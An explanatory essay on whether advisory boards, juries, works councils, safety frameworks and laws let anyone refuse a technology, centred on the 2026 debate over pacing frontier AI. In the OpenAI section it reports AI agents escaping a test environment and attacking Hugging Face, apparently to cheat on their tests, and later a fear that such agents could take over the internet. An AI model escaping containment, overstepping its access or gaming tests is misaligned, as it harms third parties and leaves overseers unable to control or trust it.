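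Axon then asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After about a year of discussion, members voted 8–4 in spring 2022 against the trial. That May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Within days Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much wider use than the one the board had rejected. Nine of the 12 members resigned, and Smith paused the project.

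The vote hadn't stopped Axon, but the resignations and the publicity they brought apparently did. Members can resign only once, however. The earlier refusal also no longer holds, since police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition in December 2025.

Smith disagreed with the board's answer. The board had already considered a milder version of the idea and given its reasons, so he would gain little by arguing that a company facing an emergency shouldn't have to wait for an unelected committee.

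### Citizens' juries and what the public would refuse

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, selected to resemble the population, who hear from experts for several days and then make recommendations. Juries can avoid the narrow membership of specialist committees, but their organisers write the question, and most questions about AI have been about the conditions of its use.

In 2019, the UK's data protection regulator and its partners held two juries of 18 people each, in Coventry and Manchester. Jurors considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme. They were asked whether accuracy or a clear explanation mattered more. They mostly preferred accuracy in the medical cases and were more inclined to want explanations in the other two. The regulator used the findings in its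 guidance on explaining AI decisions, but nobody had asked the jurors whether an algorithm should screen job applicants.

In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, put a broader question to its Citizens' Biometrics Council of 50 people, asking which uses of technologies such as face recognition were acceptable. Members mostly called for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards. British police later expanded live face recognition, and the government didn't open a consultation on a dedicated legal framework until December 2025. An Australian jury of about 30 people considered in what circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The wording allowed jurors to reject such uses altogether, but they chose a long list of conditions instead.

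Surveys suggest that people reason differently when asked about not building. In *Particip-AI* (2024), Mun and colleagues asked 295 people in the US to think up uses of AI, then describe the harms and benefits of developing and not developing them. What participants expected to happen if nobody built a system significantly influenced whether they thought anyone should. A form that covers only the proposed product leaves out the effects of not building it.

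A later survey by Mun and another group of colleagues, *Why (Not) Use AI?* (2025), asked 197 people about ten possible uses. Participants were less willing to accept AI that would replace workers, such as an AI lawyer, than AI for personal health, and they disagreed more about it. Some weighed drawbacks against benefits, while others applied a rule, for example that machines shouldn't do a particular job. Rules were common among the reasons for finding a use unacceptable, and better test results won't answer such objections. However, these were quick individual answers about imaginary products, and people might change their minds after several days on a jury.

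### Works councils

A German works council, which employees elect, has a stronger right than any of these advisers. An employer can't introduce technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance without the council's agreement. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has a neutral chair and makes a binding decision. The council can therefore delay a system and bargain over its terms, but the board may eventually approve it.

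The German right applies to AI only where the employer can use it to monitor staff. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that a works council couldn't stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they did there. French works councils have only a right to be consulted, but in February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had begun a pilot before the consultation ended. Most of the evidence comes from disputes like these, so it shows little about how often councils reject a system without a dispute.

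Works councils also represent only employees. An equivalent body in a welfare office could protect caseworkers from software that times their decisions, but would have no mandate to protect the applicants whom the software scores.

### Which features made a difference

| Body | When it considers a system | Force of a "no" | Who chooses the members | Are alternatives considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
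| Oakland's commission | Before funding or bids, for new tools | Advisory; the council decides | Council members and the mayor | Yes, by law |
| City councils that ban face recognition | Often before any proposal | Binding until repealed | Voters | Not for each use |
| West Midlands committee | From proposal to use | Advisory | The police commissioner | Often, but members may lack details of the intended use |
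| Axon's board | Before a trial or launch | Advisory | The company | Only if the board or company raises them |
| Citizens' juries | Usually before or apart from any one project | Advisory | The organisers, to mirror the public | Depends on the question |
| German works councils | Before introduction at work | Binding on monitoring, subject to conciliation | Employees | Through bargaining |

The power to refuse mattered most when the sponsor was determined to go ahead. Oakland's council, Axon and Amsterdam all proceeded after their advisers (in Amsterdam, the Participation Council) had told them not to. When the sponsor had its own doubts, advice was often enough, as with Most Serious Violence. But bodies with the power to refuse don't necessarily use it, and San Diego's council took three years to reach the answer its advisers had given in 2023.

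Timing affected how much a city gave up by refusing a system. Oakland's first surveillance centre and San Diego's streetlights came to public attention after years of planning or spending, whereas cities gave up little when they passed the early bans on face recognition. Rules about new purchases don't fully solve this, because a city's hardest decision may come at renewal, when officers already depend on the tool.

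Axon picked its own board, and the board still voted against the company twice, so independence mattered less here than one might expect. Capture is a real danger, but this board was weak because the company could ignore its advice.

The evidence about alternatives is the most limited. Oakland's council has to consider them before approving a new tool, but when the city's Privacy Advisory Commission endorsed a police report on one tool in April 2026, its motion covered only benefits, costs and civil liberties (*June 4 PAC agenda packet*, 2026). None of the refusals above clearly depended on a better alternative, unlike the French regulator's objection to face recognition at school gates, where staff could check badges instead. The ranking of the four features is tentative because it rests on a handful of well-documented cases.

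### Proposals that nobody has tried

Recent proposals would add more deliberation or better auditing. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) proposes that policymakers first agree on procedures, then discuss with others how a system would affect people's freedom and opportunities, and finally decide whether and how to respond. This process considers benefits, which most risk assessments neglect, and separates the discussion from the decision. Neither the process nor the Situate AI Guidebook's effect on which projects agencies refuse has been tested.

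Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent body to set and update the rules for AI audits. They argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that fixed standards go out of date within a year or so. The board would have auditors examine how a company develops its systems and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished product. Nobody has set up such a board for AI, and its main job would be to improve audits, not to decide which systems should exist. Manheim and colleagues also point to crewed spaceflight, where managers gave lower-level decision-makers more power to veto when they noticed problems. An AI company that did the same would give its engineers veto power, which Axon's board never had.

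## The dispute over whether to build more capable frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and a handful of companies build most of them. These companies write safety frameworks, publish risk reports and let in outside evaluators, and new laws keep adding to this compliance work. In 2026 researchers, employees and chief executives were arguing in public about whether to build such systems at all, although people in this part of the industry should be asking that question less if compliance crowds it out.

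### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. The developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, and tests its new models for them. If a model has one of these capabilities, the developer must have matching safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model, and is supposed to wait if they aren't ready.

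The framework lets a developer go ahead once it has reduced the danger enough, without having to show that anyone needs the model. It can block a model only if the developer has to stop when it can't meet the conditions, and even then the block lasts only until the developer meets them. Someone who thinks nobody should ever build machines that outperform people at everything would find no threshold in the framework at which the developer has to give up for good.

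In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the companies carried on. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first framework that September. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that frameworks were the better way to pause, because a developer would stop at a specific danger and know what it had to fix before resuming. His argument depends on developers keeping their promise to stop.

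### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with one that contains no unconditional promise to pause.

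Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It attributes this change to a collective action problem, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, those others will set the pace and the developer that paused will no longer be able to do useful safety research.

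Suppose three companies are building similar models (the numbers here are invented). The careful one adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. The other two would add 3 points each, but the careful company's example leads them to improve their safeguards, so they add only 2 each, for a total of about 5. If the careful company stops and the others drop those improvements, the total is about 6, so it should keep building. If it has no influence on its rivals, the total is about 7 with it and 6 without it, so it should stop.

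Anthropic's reasoning therefore depends heavily on how much it influences the industry, and it has an obvious interest in believing that it does so a lot. As some evidence of this influence, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that companies become much more interested in a safety practice after recruits who turned them down say it attracted them to Anthropic, which he asks new recruits to do. This is plausible, but it is an anecdote from the person with the most to gain from it.

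Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clearly no competitor will have one soon. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. It makes no such promise for the situation its argument is about, in which several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless.

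The new policy includes a version of the threshold question. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This resembles the justification principle in radiation law, except that the company decides for itself, through its chief executive and one designated officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help to choose the board, must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends largely on what competitors are doing.

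About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer can confirm that Anthropic weighed the risks against the benefits but not that it weighed them correctly. In some cases Anthropic must also have outside experts examine its reasoning, and these experts may publish their disagreement but can't stop a model.

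Anthropic seems to have dropped the promise more because of competition than because of compliance work. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. By 26 May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

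### OpenAI's two-week pause

A threshold helped slow development at OpenAI. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. The other was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework.

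Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that OpenAI paused one kind of training on Astra for two weeks and put later training runs on hold. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies in mind.

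This is modest evidence against displacement. A test for a dangerous capability led people to stop and reconsider, but the pause was short, OpenAI chose its length, and the attack on Hugging Face might have caused the pause even without a framework.

### What the new laws require

Legislators have turned parts of these voluntary frameworks into law. For the American laws, the table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

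| Law | Main duties of large frontier developers | Can an authority forbid a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
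| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce serious risks; under the code, proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Yes, on the EU market |

The bill New York's legislators passed in June 2025 included a stronger rule, which would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this rule and brought the law closer to California's. New York can still fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, but the law does not restrict which models a company can release if it publishes its framework and reports its incidents on time.

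The EU code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, so the first decision is again their own. But since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market or have it withdrawn, as The Next Web reported that month. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a company from training a model and using it only internally.

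The US government has blocked AI models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

Anthropic handles its duties under laws such as SB 53 in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its risk-benefit judgement. This looks like what Michael Power called decoupling, in which an organisation satisfies its auditors in one place and makes its decisions in another. Here it may be harmless or even useful, since the legal paperwork hasn't replaced the document in which the company discusses whether to go ahead.

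### Calls to prohibit or to pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

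The signers' demand is also conditional, but it would bar everyone from building until its conditions are met, whereas a safety framework lets a developer build until it finds a danger it can't manage. Under the prohibition, the developer also wouldn't judge whether the conditions had been met. No test result could satisfy the condition about public support, because people may reject even a safe superintelligence if, for example, they don't want machines to do all the important work.

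The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for much less. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to use those tools. They argued that no company or country will slow down alone under competitive pressure. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who were among the people best placed to slow down.

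That autumn, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His own plan was for companies to slow down but not stop training.

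Amodei (2026) addressed whether to build AI at all in a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He recalled wondering early on whether to work in AI, and concluding that the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*", because the risk depends on what developers do. He called a halt "infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not be the first to build more capable models, the benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that developers could build AI safely.

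The law Amodei proposed would give others some say in that decision. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block a model's release and its internal training or use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also wanted an agency to hold back models whose capabilities became dangerous without matching safeguards. In the industry newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) described the combination as close to a "license to train". A regulator with that power would still be judging whether a model was safe enough rather than whether anyone should want it.

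Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one. Parekh reports that the proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend).

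The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 doesn't help a driver who can't see the edge, and he thinks Anthropic's offer is more like slowing to 85. Even if six more generations of models came between the start of full self-improvement and a dangerous level of capability, 14 days for each would add only 12 weeks.

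On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Parekh points out that they did not say who would enforce the limits.

Axios reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Nobody has published how many employees hold each view.

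A few days earlier the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited its decision to drop its pause commitments. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so the list shows distrust of Anthropic more than agreement on a halt.

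### What polls have found

Most Americans who have answered polls on the subject favour caution, but the questions differ:

- In April 2023 YouGov mentioned the open letter and asked about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". 69% were in favour and 13% against.
- In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two priorities. 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", and 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.
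- In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults. 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI "until it is proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The last result is closest to the threshold question, but it combines people who want proof first with people who would always refuse. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition. Gallup's respondents could choose more rules without wanting anyone to stop, so the 80% reflects support for better compliance as much as for slower development. None of the three polls included a question that weighed a halt against a specific downside, such as a delayed cure for a disease or a Chinese lead. The polls show that many people would accept a slower pace, but they don't measure how long a halt people would tolerate.

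### The case against a halt

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that AI would prevent half of those deaths, a halt that delayed this by one year would lead to 30 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion).

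This calculation leaves out future generations and every harm short of extinction, but it shows where people disagree. By this calculation, someone should want the halt if they think the risk of extinction is 10% and a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, but not if they think the risk is tiny or the year would achieve nothing. Amodei argues that researchers would have had little to do with the extra time under the 2023 proposal, because the models of that time were too weak to be useful for studying deception or loss of control. He thinks they could use the time well now.

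A halt in one country might also let another take the lead. Amodei wants to combine slower development at home with controls on chip exports to China and better protection of American models against theft. Supporters of a prohibition can reply that China has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI, and that the two governments could agree to stop together. Each side would then need a way to check on the other. Amodei treats coordination with authoritarian governments as the part of his plan that is hardest to verify, and this difficulty is probably the strongest practical argument against an early halt.

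According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that a company gets the government to write rules that protect it from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. The charge of regulatory capture is partly reasonable, because Anthropic already does some of what the law would require, while a new company would have to pay for the same evaluators and tests before it had any revenue. Anthropic could answer that its policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and that the government could use the new power to stop Anthropic's own training runs. The risks could be real even if the motive were selfish, so the charge is a better objection to letting leading companies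 draft the rules than to having rules.

### Embedded evaluators

A good argument for auditing is that a government can't stop a dangerous training run unless it knows that the run is happening and why it is dangerous, and only somebody inside the company can find that out. Amodei says the key step towards making any promise to slow down verifiable is to use embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. Bank supervisors already work this way.

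Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI may ask them to delay publication. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the accord isn't legally binding.

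The evaluators can report a danger but have no power to stop a model. Their main job is to check whether a company follows its safety practices, so a company could pass even if it ought not to be training its next model. They are also new, and none has yet publicly told a company to halt a training run. Their evidence will matter most if a government gets the power Amodei proposes. Until then, a company can read a bad report and proceed anyway, as Axon did when its ethics board voted against Taser drones.

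### Safety as a property of models

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks this approach defines safety too narrowly. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI and mostly discussed technical ways to reduce them. Dobbe draws on system safety, a discipline that grew out of accidents in complex engineered systems. Its central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the operators, the managers and the people affected, and can't be found by examining a component. A model can be reliable, in that it does what its designers specified, and still be part of an unsafe system.

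Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. An engineer can identify the hazards of a braking system because its use is known, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. If Dobbe is right, passing every test in a developer's framework shows only that a model didn't do certain bad things under test conditions.

The criticism is fair to the capability tests but less fair to the rest of the frameworks. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations for the most capable models include limits on what its own staff, including the chief executive, could do with them, which is a rule about an organisation. Dobbe's conclusion may also be too broad, since it would apply to electricity and computers, which people also use for purposes nobody could have listed. But Dobbe does identify a real gap. Companies chose the thresholds and based them on catastrophes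 such as biological weapons and loss of control. The conditions for going ahead don't include the objections of a town that opposes a data centre or of workers who don't want a machine to replace them.

### Whether compliance displaced the question

Compliance has not displaced public debate over whether to build more capable frontier models. People called for a pause before Anthropic published its first safety framework, and about two years after it appeared they were calling for a prohibition. Many of the people closest to the debate signed public letters, which is evidence against the claim that compliance silenced it. The comparison over time isn't controlled, because models also became far more capable during that period, and the calls might have been even louder without the frameworks.

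In a few cases, compliance has helped people keep asking whether to build more capable models. OpenAI had a threshold that its staff could point to when Astra approached it. When Anthropic withdrew its written promise to pause, critics could quote the promise, which made the company easier to accuse than one that had never made one.

The best evidence that compliance has displaced the question of whether to build is the change in what AI companies propose. Their leaders now discuss how fast to build and under what conditions, and treat the decision to build as settled. But they justify this by citing competitors, China and the benefits of AI, and those reasons would remain even if there were no audits or frameworks.
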